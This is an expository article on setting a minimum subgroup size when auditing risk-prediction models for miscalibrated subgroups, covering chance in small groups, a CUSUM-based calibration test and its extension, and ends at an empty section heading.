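# Minimum subgroup size in searches for miscalibrated subgroups

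## Why the smallest subgroups tend to look the worst

A risk prediction model uses recorded facts about a person to estimate the probability of an event, such as an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days or death in intensive care. Auditors can check these probabilities by searching the population for subgroups in which they are wrong. A minimum subgroup size restricts the search to subgroups that contain at least a fixed share of the population or a fixed number of people. Without this restriction, the subgroup that looks worst is often a handful of people whose outcomes were unlucky.

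A model is *calibrated* for a group when its average predicted probability matches the rate at which the event occurs in that group. As Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, the event should happen to roughly 20 of every 100 people whose predicted risk is 20%. The *gap* is the true event rate minus the predicted probability, for one person or averaged over a subgroup, so a positive gap means that the model under-predicts. No real model has a gap of exactly zero everywhere, so the auditor also picks a *tolerance*, δ, which is the largest gap they will accept. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?*, set δ at 0.05 when they audited a hospital readmission model, so a true rate of 0.24 against a prediction of 0.20 would have passed.

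The auditor sees only outcomes, not the true event rate. Each outcome is 1 if the person had the event and 0 if they did not. A person's *observed residual* is their outcome minus their predicted probability. For a prediction of 0.20, the residual is either 0.80 or −0.20, however good the model is. Only the average residual over many people comes close to the gap between the true event rate and the predicted probability.

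A *subgroup* is a set of people the auditor can describe by their recorded features, such as women over 70 with diabetes. Its *prevalence* is its share of the population, and the *minimum prevalence*, ε, is the smallest share a subgroup can have and still be included in the search.

### Why auditors search many subgroups

People usually check calibration overall and in a few named groups, but these averages can hide large errors. Modenesi and colleagues audited a commercial care-management score on public synthetic data, after converting the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions (a count rather than a probability). Overall calibration looked excellent, with an average of 1.35 conditions predicted and 1.36 observed, because errors in different groups cancelled out. The prediction was too low by 0.78 conditions for patients with hypertension and many earlier conditions, who made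 up a third of the data, and too high by between 0.19 and 0.72 in four healthier groups.

Checking a few named groups does not solve this problem. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, it accepts half of each gender and half of each race, but no black women. This example concerns selection rates, but calibration can fail in the same way. Suppose that a model predicts 0.20 for everyone, while the true rate is 0.30 for black men and white women and 0.10 for everyone else. The gap between the prediction and the true rate is then zero for each race and each gender, even though the prediction is off by 0.10 for everyone.

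The obvious remedy is to check combinations of attributes too, but n yes-or-no attributes have 2ⁿ combinations. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 subgroups from a fairly modest European list: three binary attributes, one with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. An audit sample of 2,000 people could not include someone from every subgroup. Auditors also don't always know which attributes to combine. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, used an algorithm to divide patients from a large heart-attack trial according to where six mortality models went wrong, and most of the resulting subgroups involved three or more variables. An auditor would be unlikely to specify in advance, for example, the subgroup of 5,013 patients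 outside the United States with a long time to treatment relief and no earlier cardiovascular disease, whose risk one model substantially under-predicted.

### What chance does to small groups

So auditors have good reason to search widely. The trouble is what a wide search finds when there is nothing to find.

Suppose a model predicts 0.20 for each of 2,000 people, and each person does have a 20% chance of the event, independently of the others. The model is then perfectly calibrated and every subgroup has a true gap of zero, so any gap in the data is noise.

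Now the auditor splits the 2,000 people into 200 groups of 10. The standard error of a group's event rate, the typical amount by which it differs from the true rate by chance, is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 10), or about 0.13. A group shows a gap of 0.40 or more only if at least six of its ten members have the event, which has probability 0.0064. The chance that at least one of the 200 groups shows such a gap is 1 − (1 − 0.0064)²⁰⁰, or about 72%, even though the model is flawless.

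With the same people in 10 groups of 200 instead, the standard error falls to about 0.028, and the largest of the ten gaps is typically about 0.04. A gap of 0.40 does not happen, because it would be fourteen standard errors out.

Part of the difference comes from the size of the chance swings, which is inversely proportional to the square root of group size. The rest comes from the number of groups, since ten groups of 10 would have produced a gap of 0.40 only about 6% of the time. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) make the same point about tests in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*. If each test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, eight independent tests have a 34% chance of raising at least one, and a search may run hundreds or thousands of tests. Real searches combine both effects, because each added attribute makes the groups smaller and more numerous.

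The pattern is much older than machine learning. *The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) maps kidney-cancer rates across US counties. The counties with the lowest rates and those with the highest are both mostly rural, with small populations, in the Midwest, South and West, and they are often next to each other. Clean air and fresh food are therefore a poor explanation for the low rates. In a county of 100 people, a single cancer death moves the rate from among the lowest in the country to among the highest. Wainer found the same pattern in test scores from 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. The smallest 3% of schools had six of the 50 best scores in fifth-grade reading, about four times their share, but small schools were also over-represented among the 50 worst. An auditor who searches only for bad results doesn't see the small groups that did well by chance, which would suggest that the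 bad results might be chance too.

The problem is worse when a search can redraw its groups, because it can leave out people who shrink the gap. In *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for searches for unusual outcomes, not for miscalibration. If a subgroup mixes people with different outcome distributions, some part of it deviates from the population more than the whole does, so with no minimum size the most deviating subgroup is never a mixture. For average gaps, some part always scores at least as high as the whole, because the average of the whole lies between the averages of its parts. With raw residuals, the splitting can continue until one person is left. In the example above, anyone who had the event has a residual of 0.80, and no group can have a higher average.

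A minimum size stops the search from ending at one person, but it still allows subgroups chosen by their outcomes. Kearns and colleagues remark that one could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the group of people it misclassified. The equivalent here is everyone who had the event, roughly 400 of the 2,000 people. Their average residual is 0.80, and their prevalence of about 20% would clear almost any minimum. The auditor therefore also has to restrict the search to subgroups that a reasonably simple rule can pick out from the features, without using the outcomes.

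### Noise and relevance

Auditors set a minimum subgroup size because findings in very small subgroups may be unreliable or unimportant, and they often give both reasons together. Chung and colleagues, who measure loss (a penalty for wrong predictions) rather than calibration, warn that a search without safeguards returns slices of data that are either false discoveries or too small to matter to the model's overall quality. Yang and colleagues likewise call very small subgroups either statistically unreliable or uninteresting because nobody can act on them. Their example of an actionable subgroup is a set of hospital patients large enough for a future clinical trial.

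More data reduces the noise in a small subgroup's event rate, but it doesn't settle whether an alarm about one person in 200 justifies rebuilding the model. A subgroup with a prevalence of 0.5% has 10 members in a sample of 2,000, too few to estimate its event rate reliably. In a sample of 200,000 it has 1,000 members, and the standard error at a predicted risk of 0.20 is about 0.013, which largely removes the objection about noise.

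Noise is therefore a reason to require a minimum number of people per subgroup in the audit data. Neher and Wolfson chose at least 50 as a practical balance between stable estimates and keeping enough subgroups. With 50 people and a predicted risk of 0.20, the standard error is still 0.057, so a gap of 0.10 is within two standard errors of zero. For binary outcomes, Modenesi and colleagues ask for 100 observations, at least 10 expected events and at least 10 expected non-events. They compute the expected numbers from the predictions so that the outcomes cannot influence which groups qualify, and they report a group that falls short as untested instead of merging it with another. How well a minimum prevalence guards against noise depends on the sample size. At ε = 5%, the smallest admissible group has 100 members in a sample of 2,000 but only 20 in a sample of 400, where the standard error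 at a predicted risk of 0.20 is 0.09.

Whether a subgroup is large enough to matter depends on the population, and statistics cannot settle it. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) test for loss of performance between one setting and another. They ask a domain expert to set the minimum subgroup size before the analysis because they are concerned about alarm fatigue, in which people who receive many trivial warnings tend to stop heeding any of them. But a small share can still be a large number of people. Modenesi and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate that health systems in the United States apply care-management tools to about 200 million people a year, and 0.5% of that is a million.

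### Three ways to score a candidate

The score used to rank candidate subgroups affects how likely small groups are to appear near the top of the list. The simplest score is the average gap, which the auditor estimates by the mean observed residual. Another is the average gap divided by its standard error, which measures the gap relative to the noise expected in a group of that size. Chung and colleagues compute a ratio of this kind, a t-statistic, for differences in loss. A third is the gap multiplied by the subgroup's prevalence, which Kearns and colleagues use for selection rates and false positive rates.

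### Testing what a search turns up

Whichever score the auditor uses, they have to decide whether the top candidate reflects more than noise. The standard tool is a hypothesis test, which starts from a *null hypothesis*, a claim that is kept unless there is strong evidence against it. Here, the null hypothesis is that the model is calibrated to within the tolerance. The auditor computes a statistic from the data and rejects the null hypothesis if the statistic exceeds a *critical value*. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a *Type I error*, and the auditor sets the critical value high enough to keep the probability of that error below a chosen level, usually 5%.

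An auditor tests a single group of 10 from the example, picked before anyone has looked at the outcomes, with a tolerance of zero. If the model is right, four or more events occur about 12% of the time and five or more about 3%, so the auditor rejects the model if there are at least five events.

*Power* is the probability that a test detects a problem that exists. Reinhart (2015), in *Statistics Done Wrong*, explains it with a coin. A fair coin flipped 100 times shows between 40 and 60 heads in 95% of trials, so the power to catch a rigged coin is the probability that its number of heads falls outside that range. Power rises with the size of the bias and the number of flips. If the true event rate in the group of 10 is 0.40, twice the prediction, five or more events occur only about 37% of the time, so the auditor misses a serious error in nearly two cases out of three.

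Searching many groups reduces power further. An auditor who reports the worst of 200 groups needs a critical value that the worst of 200 well-calibrated groups would seldom reach, which raises it from five events to eight. The group with a true rate of 0.40 now reaches it about 1% of the time. The test would almost always detect a group of size 200 with the same true rate, even after a correction for searching ten such groups.

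Some groups are too small for any result to be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) works out the limits for selection rates. If a classifier rejects 30% of the population, a group of 10 must have at least six rejections for the disparity to be significant. If it rejects 90%, a group must have at least 35 members, all of them rejected. Finding no significant disparity in a small group therefore does not show that the model works for that group.

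With *sample splitting*, the auditor chooses candidate subgroups on one part of the data and tests them on the rest, so the critical value doesn't have to rise as much. In the example, the group had six events out of ten by luck, and the expected number among ten new people who fit the same description is two. If the auditor selects only one candidate to test, the critical value returns to that of a single test. However, splitting leaves every subgroup with fewer members in the test data, which is a bigger problem for subgroups that were already small.

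*Cross-validation* recovers some of that loss. The auditor divides the data into several parts, or folds, searches all but one of them, tests on the one left out, and repeats this until each fold has been the test data once. Feng and colleagues used four folds in their simulations of a score-based cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which works from a running total of residuals. Every observation was therefore used for testing, but only to test the results of a search that had excluded it. The four searches share most of their data, so their results are not independent, and the critical value has to remain valid despite that. Modenesi and colleagues instead test on a single audit sample, fixed from the start, and accept having fewer observations to test on.

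## A calibration test that can ignore subgroups below a set size

The CUSUM test that Feng and colleagues developed checks whether there are people for whom the model's probabilities are off by more than the tolerance. It isn't designed to identify exactly who those people are or to repair the model. Feng and colleagues chose this narrower question because it needs less data. Methods that look for subgroups to revise, or that revise the model directly, typically need tens or hundreds of thousands of observations for their guarantees to hold, whereas their hospital audit used between 2,000 and 8,000. The main text of their paper uses no minimum subgroup size, but a short appendix adds one.

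### The null hypothesis counts people

A person's true event rate is the rate among everyone with the same recorded features. Write x for the features, p̂(x) for the predicted probability and p₀(x) for the true rate, and let A be the set of all x for which |p₀(x) − p̂(x)| > δ. The hypotheses are

H₀: Pr(X ∈ A) ≤ ε

H₁: Pr(X ∈ A) > ε

The null hypothesis is thus that the share of people whose gap exceeds δ, in either direction, is at most ε.

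For a hospital with 50,000 patients, a tolerance of 0.05 and an ε of 0.02, the null hypothesis is true if no more than 1,000 patients have predictions that are off by more than five percentage points. If twenty unrelated subgroups of 100 patients each have larger gaps than that, the total is 2,000 and the null hypothesis is false, although each subgroup holds only 0.2% of the patients. If a single subgroup of 900 patients has gaps of 0.40 and everyone else is within the tolerance, the null hypothesis is true. So ε limits the total number of patients outside the tolerance, which is the same as setting a minimum subgroup size only if all of those patients belong to one subgroup.

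When ε is zero, the null hypothesis is that practically nobody's gap exceeds the tolerance δ. Every subgroup's average gap is then within δ, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. If δ is also zero, this is called *strong calibration*. Most earlier tests set both δ and ε to zero and compared people only by their predicted probability. For example, they checked whether 20% of those with a prediction of 0.20 had the event. With enough data, such a test rejects a model over an error too small to matter. A positive δ lets the test ignore trivially small errors, and a positive ε lets it ignore errors that affect trivially few people.

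### Turning predicted residuals into a running total

The one-sided test looks only for people whose risk the model under-predicts by more than δ. A mirror-image test looks for over-prediction.

The auditor first splits the records into a training set and a test set, then fits several residual models on the training set. Each residual model predicts a person's observed residual from the recorded features and the audited model's prediction. Feng and colleagues used random forests, which average many decision trees, and a form of logistic regression that includes products of pairs of features. They got several residual models from each method by varying the depth of the trees and the strength of the regularization.

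Call one residual model's prediction ĝ(x). Together with a cut-off c, which is zero or higher, it defines a detector:

h(x) = ĝ(x) if ĝ(x) > c, and 0 otherwise.

The candidate subgroup is everyone for whom h is positive. A high cut-off keeps only the few people with the largest predicted residuals. A cut-off of zero keeps everyone whose risk the audited model under-predicts, according to the residual model.

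For each person in the test part, the auditor then subtracts p̂(x) + δ, capped at 1, from the outcome and multiplies the result by h(x). On average this product is positive only for people in the candidate subgroup whose true rate exceeds the prediction by more than δ. The formula comes from a *score test*, a test of whether a small change to a model would make the data more likely. Here the log odds of the event are those of p̂(x) + δ, plus θ times h(x). The slope of the log-likelihood at θ = 0 is (Y − p̂(x) − δ)h(x), where Y is the outcome, so a positive total means raising the predictions in the candidate subgroup would fit the outcomes better.

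The auditor doesn't know which cut-off is best, so they try them all. They order the people in the test part by predicted residual, highest first, and lower the cut-off so that people enter the candidate subgroup one at a time. The sum of the products becomes a running total, the *cumulative score*. If the residual model ranks the people with gaps above δ first, the total climbs as they enter, then levels off or falls. A later peak suggests a larger subgroup, and a steeper climb suggests larger gaps. Engineers chart the same kind of running total over time to find when a production process went wrong.

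The test statistic is the highest point on any of the curves, divided by the number of people in the test part:

T = max over residual models and cut-offs of (1/n₂) Σ (Yᵢ − p̂(Xᵢ) − δ) h(Xᵢ).

Trying every cut-off helps most when the residual models are poor. A residual model trained on a small sample may be right about the worst cases but little better than guessing about the rest. With the cut-off fixed at zero, the sum would include all these poor predictions, and their noise could hide the signal from the worst cases.

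### The critical value

A maximum over many curves and cut-offs will be above zero by chance, so the auditor simulates how high it gets when nothing is wrong. They keep the people in the test part and the residual models fixed, replace each real outcome with a random one that equals 1 with probability p̂(x) + δ, and recompute T. They repeat this many times and use the value that the simulated T exceeds 5% of the time as the critical value.

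The simulation uses p̂(x) + δ because, with ε at zero, this is the highest true rate that the null hypothesis permits for each person. Feng and colleagues prove that this is the worst case by giving each person one random number between 0 and 1. The person has the event in reality if the number is no higher than their true rate, and in the simulation if it is no higher than p̂(x) + δ. Everyone who has the event in reality therefore has it in the simulation too, and a few others may as well. Detectors are never negative, so an extra event never lowers the running totals. The simulated peak is therefore at least as high as the real one, so the real one exceeds the critical value at most 5% of the time.

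This argument holds for any number of people and however poor the residual models are. A useless residual model lowers the test's power but can't raise its Type I error. The argument does require people's outcomes to be independent. Modenesi and colleagues audited intensive-care predictions for patients who were clustered by hospital. They allowed for this clustering in their confidence intervals and in their rule on group size, which also required each group they tested to include patients from at least 15 hospitals, with no more than 20% from any one hospital.

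Adding residual models slowly raises the critical value, because the maximum is taken over more curves. In Feng and colleagues' lower bound on power, the number of residual models appears only inside a logarithm. With 1,000 people in the test part and a 5% error level, going from 7 residual models to 70 raises the signal that the bound requires by roughly 9%. The bound also suggests giving the training part just enough data for the residual models to learn a useful order, and using the rest for testing. However, its constants are unknown, so the auditor can't use it to calculate where to make the split.

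### The restriction on cut-offs

To test with an ε above zero, the appendix makes a single change. The auditor considers only those cut-offs for which

E[1{h(X) > 0}] > ε,

which means that the detector covers more than a share ε of the population. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

Suppose the test part contains ten people, each with a predicted risk of 0.15, and the tolerance is 0.05. Each outcome then contributes 0.80 if the person had the event and −0.20 if not. Only the first two people in order of predicted residual had the event. For simplicity, everyone in the candidate subgroup has a weight of 1 instead of their predicted residual.

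| Position | Share covered | Outcome | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 20% | 1 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 30% | 0 | −0.20 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 40% | 0 | −0.20 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 50% | 0 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 60% | 0 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 70% | 0 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 80% | 0 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 90% | 0 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 100% | 0 | −0.20 | 0.00 |

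Without a minimum size, the peak is 1.6, after two people. With an ε of 0.30, the detector must cover more than 30% of the people, so a candidate subgroup of three is still too small. The search therefore starts at the fourth person, and the peak is 1.2.

Neither peak would be unusual if all ten people had the event with probability 0.20. The unrestricted peak would reach 1.6 or more about 19% of the time, and the restricted peak would reach 1.2 or more about 31% of the time. The auditor would need a peak of at least 2.6 to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level, for example from four events among the first seven people.

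Under the restriction, the first two people's events still count towards every later total, but the auditor has to judge those two people together with the next two. The real test also gives the people at the front more weight. If the predicted residuals of the first four are 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the weighted total is 0.56 after two people and 0.50 after four. The minimum then lowers the peak by about a tenth, compared with a quarter when the weights were equal.

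A residual model may predict positive residuals for only a few people. If their share is ε or less, no cut-off qualifies, not even zero, and the search excludes that model.

### Why the simulation needs the same restriction

The critical value describes how high the peak gets by chance, which depends on how many cut-offs the search covers. The auditor must therefore apply the minimum subgroup size to the simulated outcomes as well as the real ones.

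If an auditor applies the minimum only to the real outcomes, the simulated peaks can come from very small groups, where luck has the most effect, but the real peak can't. The critical value may then be higher than necessary, which reduces the test's power. Applying the minimum only to the simulations produces false alarms. In the ten-person example, an auditor who took the unrestricted peak of 1.6 but simulated with an ε of 0.30 would conclude that luck produces such a peak 18% of the time, when the correct figure is 19%. The error is slight because this minimum removes only three of the ten cut-offs. With an ε of 0.80, which leaves only the last two cut-offs, the figure would have been 12%.

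The auditor can easily apply the same restriction to the real data and every simulated dataset because prevalence depends only on features. Once the auditor has trained the residual models, the features of the people in the test part determine how many of them each detector covers. The outcomes in the test part don't affect this count, so the permitted cut-offs are the same for all the datasets.

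The proof would fail if the rule used the outcomes. Suppose the auditor accepted only candidate subgroups with at least five people who did *not* have the event. Each extra event in the simulation would then make it harder for a subgroup to qualify, and the highest peak could disappear from the search because more of its members had the event. The simulated peak would no longer be sure to match or exceed the real one. The minimum that Modenesi and colleagues set on non-events avoids this problem because it applies to expected non-events, not observed ones.

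The auditor must still estimate prevalence, because the condition applies to the population, not the sample. With 500 people in the test part, a detector that covers exactly 2% of the population will typically cover between 4 and 16 of them. If a cut-off selects a subgroup close to the minimum size, the subgroup's share of the sample can therefore fall above or below the minimum by chance. Records without outcomes would help estimate prevalence, and a hospital often has many of them, for instance from patients whose 30 days are not yet over.

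It is also unclear how the appendix's condition, h(X) > 0, applies to the two-sided test, which looks for over- and under-prediction at once. In this test, the auditor ranks people by the absolute value of their predicted residual, and the detector is negative for people whose risk the model seems to over-predict. Taken literally, the condition excludes these people from the count. The null hypothesis includes errors in both directions, so it makes more sense to count everyone for whom the detector is not zero.

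### One cut-off, several folds

Feng and colleagues prefer a cross-validated version of the test, which tests on every record, whereas the single-split methods in their simulations tested on only a quarter of the records. With four folds, the auditor fits each residual model specification, such as "a forest with trees of depth 4", four times and predicts each person's residual using the fit that did not train on them. The auditor then adds up the scores from all four folds and looks for the highest total across specifications and cut-offs.

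The cut-off is the same in every fold, but it doesn't select the same kind of people in each. The four versions were trained on different data, so one may predict larger residuals than another or rank people differently. If 2,000 people are split into four folds of 500, a cut-off of 0.10 might select 25 people in the first fold, 5 in the second, 10 in the third and 5 in the fourth. Whether this meets a minimum prevalence of 0.02 depends on whether prevalence is measured across all the folds or within each one.

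Feng and colleagues don't specify whether the minimum applies to all folds together or to each fold separately. If the auditor pools the folds, the cut-off selects 45 of 2,000 people, or 2.25%, and qualifies. If each fold must select more than 10 people to meet the minimum, three of the four fail. According to the appendix, "the corresponding detector" must cover more than ε. Each fold in the cross-validated test has its own detector, which supports counting fold by fold, but the statistic is a sum over all folds, which supports pooling.

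Pooling gives more stable counts. Suppose a cut-off selects 3% of the population in every fold, and the minimum is 2%. It selects 15 people per fold on average, but about 39% of the time at least one of the four folds will have 10 or fewer by chance, and the cut-off will fail the fold-by-fold rule. The pooled count falls to 40 or fewer less than 1% of the time. But pooling can accept a cut-off that selects 41 people in one fold and nobody in the other three, in which case all the evidence comes from one version of the residual model. An auditor who pools should therefore also report the count in each fold.

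Both rules permit small groups. A group at the minimum of 0.02 has about 10 people per fold and 40 overall, too few for a reliable event rate, so the critical value has to provide most of the protection against noise.

### Exact and approximate control of false alarms

With a single split, the probability of a Type I error stays below the chosen level at any sample size. For cross-validation, Feng and colleagues prove only that any excess over that level shrinks towards zero as the audit sample grows.

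The difference arises because each person's outcome now counts towards the test in that person's own fold and also helps to train the residual models for the other folds. The simulation replaces the outcomes but leaves the trained residual models unchanged, as if they had been trained on separate data. To justify this, Feng and colleagues assume that, as the data grow, training on another sample of the same size would produce nearly the same detector at every cut-off. The detectors don't have to converge to the truth, whereas earlier work on worst-case performance assumed that the estimated models did so fast enough.

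Feng and colleagues used simulation to check how large the sample must be, with a tolerance of 0.025. They trained a logistic regression on 10,000 observations, then generated audit outcomes whose true rates were exactly 0.025 above its target, the hardest case for the test. They found that the cross-validated test kept to the intended Type I error rate of 10% even with 100 people in the audit. However, they ran only 100 repetitions, so an error rate of 10% has a standard error of three percentage points. The simulation would have revealed a badly inflated error rate, but not necessarily one of 13%.

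Both the proofs and this simulation concern an ε of zero, and the appendix that introduces the minimum contains no separate proof for it.

### Experiments without a minimum

Feng and colleagues compared their test with five others. Two order people by predicted probability alone. Of these, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test sorts people into bins and compares observed with expected events in each, and a score test checks whether a simple rescaling of the predictions would fit better. The other three tests use the data to learn where the model goes wrong. One bins people by their predicted residual. The other two compute a score as the new test does but fix the cut-off at zero, one using cross-validation and the other a single split. All six tests used the same method for finding critical values, and Feng and colleagues adapted the tests with bins to allow for a tolerance.

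Feng and colleagues simulated a population in which each person had ten features. One formula generated the event for most people, and another generated it for the 9% in one corner of the feature space. They audited a logistic regression, which could not represent the change of formula, and a random forest, which could represent it but learned it slowly. With tolerances of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.075, the share of people whose gap exceeded the tolerance was 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 for the logistic regression, and 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 for the forest. Over 100 repetitions, the new test had the highest power in every setting. The tests that used only the predicted probability had the lowest power, and the adaptive score tests had up to twice the power of the test with bins. The new test's advantage over a fixed cut-off of zero was largest in small samples.

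The audits also showed why one kind of residual model isn't enough. Forest residual models were usually best at detecting miscalibration in the logistic regression, whose errors had a sharp boundary that trees find easily. They were poor at detecting it in the audited forest, which had already captured most of the patterns trees can find. For that forest, the highest peak usually came from the logistic residual models.

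These simulations provide little information about minimum sizes. Feng and colleagues set ε to zero throughout, and the smallest miscalibrated share was 0.3, many times larger than a typical minimum of 0.02 or 0.05, so such a minimum would probably have changed few of the results. The paper reports no experiments with a minimum, so it doesn't show how much the restriction reduces power or how many unwanted alarms it prevents.

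The two audits on real data come closer to cases where a minimum would matter. In the first, Feng and colleagues trained a random forest on 22,000 patients at Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital to predict unplanned readmission within 30 days, and audited it by demographic variables. In the second, they trained a neural network on 8,000 online comments to predict whether a comment was toxic, and audited it on up to 6,000 other comments. The tolerance was 0.05 in both, and the new test again rejected more often than the other tests. It found that the hospital model over-predicted risk for some patients and the comment model under-predicted toxicity for some comments.

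The comment model's running total climbed steadily, which suggests that the errors were widespread, while the hospital model's rose briefly and then dropped, so the miscalibrated subgroup was probably small. If an auditor had set ε above the share at which the hospital model's curve peaked, the search would have begun on the downward slope, and the statistic would have been lower. The test might still have rejected the model, depending on how fast the curve fell.

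In the 2023 preprint, Feng and colleagues report a different hospital audit, of a forest model they trained on 250,000 patients to predict death within one year. They set the tolerance at 0.025. Over 40 repetitions, with audit samples of 4,000 to 8,000, their test's rate of rejecting the model for under-predicting risk reached 100%, more than five times the rate of any other test. The running total again rose sharply and then fell a long way. When they followed this up, they found the under-prediction among patients under 60 whose predicted risk was above 40%. A minimum subgroup size could hide a subgroup like this because few people under 60 have a predicted risk of death that high, but an underestimate could matter a great deal for those who do.

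Members of the same research group have since run experiments with a minimum subgroup size, though not on calibration. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) test whether average performance, such as the share of correct answers, falls below a target in any subgroup with a prevalence of at least ε, which they set at 0.05. In their null hypothesis, the minimum applies to each subgroup, not to the total number of people affected.

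### An audit of skin-cancer models

Dominique, Lam and colleagues also applied the calibration test in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking* (2025). They audited the winning entry in a 2020 competition to detect melanoma from photographs of the skin. The entry combines the predictions of 18 neural networks, and they tested two of those networks separately as well. They used 10,982 images from the competition, 261 of which showed melanomas, and 603 images from a New York cancer centre, 95 of which showed melanomas.

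The audit used the cross-validated version with eight logistic residual models. The models used the patient's age and sex, the site of the lesion, the hospital or skin type where the data included it, and numerical features taken from inside the audited networks. There were twelve tests, covering three networks, two sets of images and two directions of error, and all of them rejected calibration with a reported p-value of 0.0. A p-value from simulation cannot really be zero, so 0.0 means that either none of the simulated statistics was as high as the real one or so few were that the value rounds to zero.

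Dominique and colleagues set the tolerance to zero and mention no minimum prevalence, so their audit lacked both safeguards against trivial findings. About 2.4% of the competition images show a melanoma, and with 10,982 images the standard error of that rate is roughly 0.15 percentage points. An average over-prediction of half a percentage point would be more than three standard errors from zero. The rejections therefore show that the models are not perfectly calibrated, which is true of almost any model, but give little information about the size of the errors or how many patients they affect.

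For the winning entry on the competition images, the test statistic was 127.33 for over-prediction and 8.45 for under-prediction. Dominique and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of images on each side, and conclude that the model is more prone to overestimating risk than underestimating it. That fits its many false positives on the same images.

It is also not entirely clear which detectors they searched. Their printed formula for the statistic fixes the cut-off at zero, as in the simpler tests that Feng and colleagues used for comparison, but their charts show the running total for the whole ordered sequence. If the cut-off is zero, the candidate subgroup is everyone with a positive predicted residual. A minimum prevalence could then exclude a whole residual model, but it could not stop the search from settling on a small group, because the test would not search over subgroup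 sizes.

Dominique and colleagues were surprised that skin type did not emerge as an important factor in the New York images. They suggest that there were too few patients with darker skin, or that the test favours features with stronger signals or larger subgroups. Of the 603 images, 22 (3.6%) were of skin type IV, the darkest present, and only three of those showed a melanoma. This group would have fallen below a 5% minimum. But leaving out the minimum did not help much, because three melanomas are too few to show whether the predictions for these patients were right.

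They also note that each test found only one miscalibrated subgroup, and wonder whether the method is insensitive to small, overlapping groups. It may be, but the test would find only one set of people even if the model were wrong about several unrelated groups, because the statistic is a single maximum, taken at one cut-off on one curve.

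## How a group below the minimum can still set off the alarm

To extend their calibration test to an ε above zero, Feng and colleagues require the detector to cover more than a share ε of the population. The null hypothesis, however, is about the people whose gap really exceeds the tolerance. If there are too few of these people to violate it, the search can still add people with accurate predictions until the detector is large enough, and the test can then reject a true null hypothesis. This follows from the definitions, though no published criticism of the test seems to mention it.

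### Padding out a small group

Suppose ε and δ are both 0.05. The model under-predicts risk by 0.30 for 4% of people and is exactly right for everyone else. Only 4% of people have a gap above the tolerance, so the null hypothesis is true.

A detector that covers just those 4% is too small to qualify. Suppose that it also covers another 2% of people, whose predictions are right, and gives everyone a weight of 1. Each person in the small group adds 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 to the expected score, and each of the others subtracts 0.05. Averaged over the whole population, the expected score is

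0.04 × 0.25 − 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.009.

The padded detector covers 6% of people, so it qualifies, and its expected score is above zero. The critical value shrinks towards zero as the test data grow, so with enough data the test rejects.

A group below the minimum can set off the alarm even when the test part has only 1,000 people. Suppose the model predicts 0.15 for everyone and the true rate in the small group is 0.45. The detector selects about 60 people, 40 from the small group and 20 others. In the simulation that sets the critical value, each of the 60 has the event with probability 0.20. That gives 12 events on average and 18 or more only about 4% of the time, so the auditor rejects at 18 or more. The real outcomes give 21 events on average, so the auditor rejects about 84% of the time. With 2,000 people in the test part, the auditor rejects about 98% of the time, although the intended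 Type I error rate was 5%. These figures are for a single detector chosen in advance. A search over many cut-offs has a higher critical value and needs somewhat more data.

Some people would not call this a false alarm. In a hospital with 50,000 patients, the small group has 2,000 members, and their risk is three times what the model predicts. The hospital would probably want to know that. But an auditor who concluded that more than 5% of patients had predictions outside the tolerance would be wrong, and an auditor who chose ε = 0.05 to avoid alarms about smaller groups would still get one.

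### How small the group can be

Let p be the prevalence of the small group and e its *excess*, the amount by which its gap is above the tolerance. Let s be the *slack* elsewhere, the amount by which everyone else's gap is below the tolerance. To reach the minimum, the detector needs a further share ε − p of people. With equal weights, the expected score is positive if

p × e > (ε − p) × s,

which rearranges to

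p > εs / (e + s).

In the example, e is 0.25 and s is 0.05, so the boundary is 0.05 × 0.05 / 0.30, or about 0.8%. In the hospital with 50,000 patients, a group of about 420 could set off an alarm that the auditor meant to reserve for groups of more than 2,500.

The boundary depends heavily on the size and direction of the model's calibration error for everyone else. If the model over-predicts their risk by 0.05, the slack is 0.10 and the boundary rises to 1.4%. If it under-predicts their risk by 0.04, which is still within the tolerance, the slack is 0.01 and the boundary falls to 0.2%.

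With a tolerance of zero and perfect calibration elsewhere, there is no slack and the boundary is zero. Padding then lowers the group's average gap without cancelling it, so the minimum dilutes small groups but excludes none. The same arithmetic appears in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), a paper about AI agents. If a failure has probability p, and p is at most α, the average failure rate over the worst share α of cases is p/α, which shrinks as p does but stays above zero whenever p is above zero.

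Padding works for even smaller groups in the real test, because the test weights each person by their predicted residual and the size rule sets no lower limit on the weights. Suppose the residual model predicts 0.30 for the small group and 0.01 for the people who pad it. Each person in the padding then counts a thirtieth as much as a member of the small group, and the boundary drops from 0.8% to 0.03%, or about 17 patients in 50,000. For any group above the tolerance, however few people it has, a small enough weight on the padding gives a detector that satisfies the size rule and has a positive expected score. A search over every non-negative detector that satisfies the size rule would therefore test the same hypothesis as one with ε set to zero. In practice, the search covers only the detectors that the residual models produce.

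### Why the proof does not carry over

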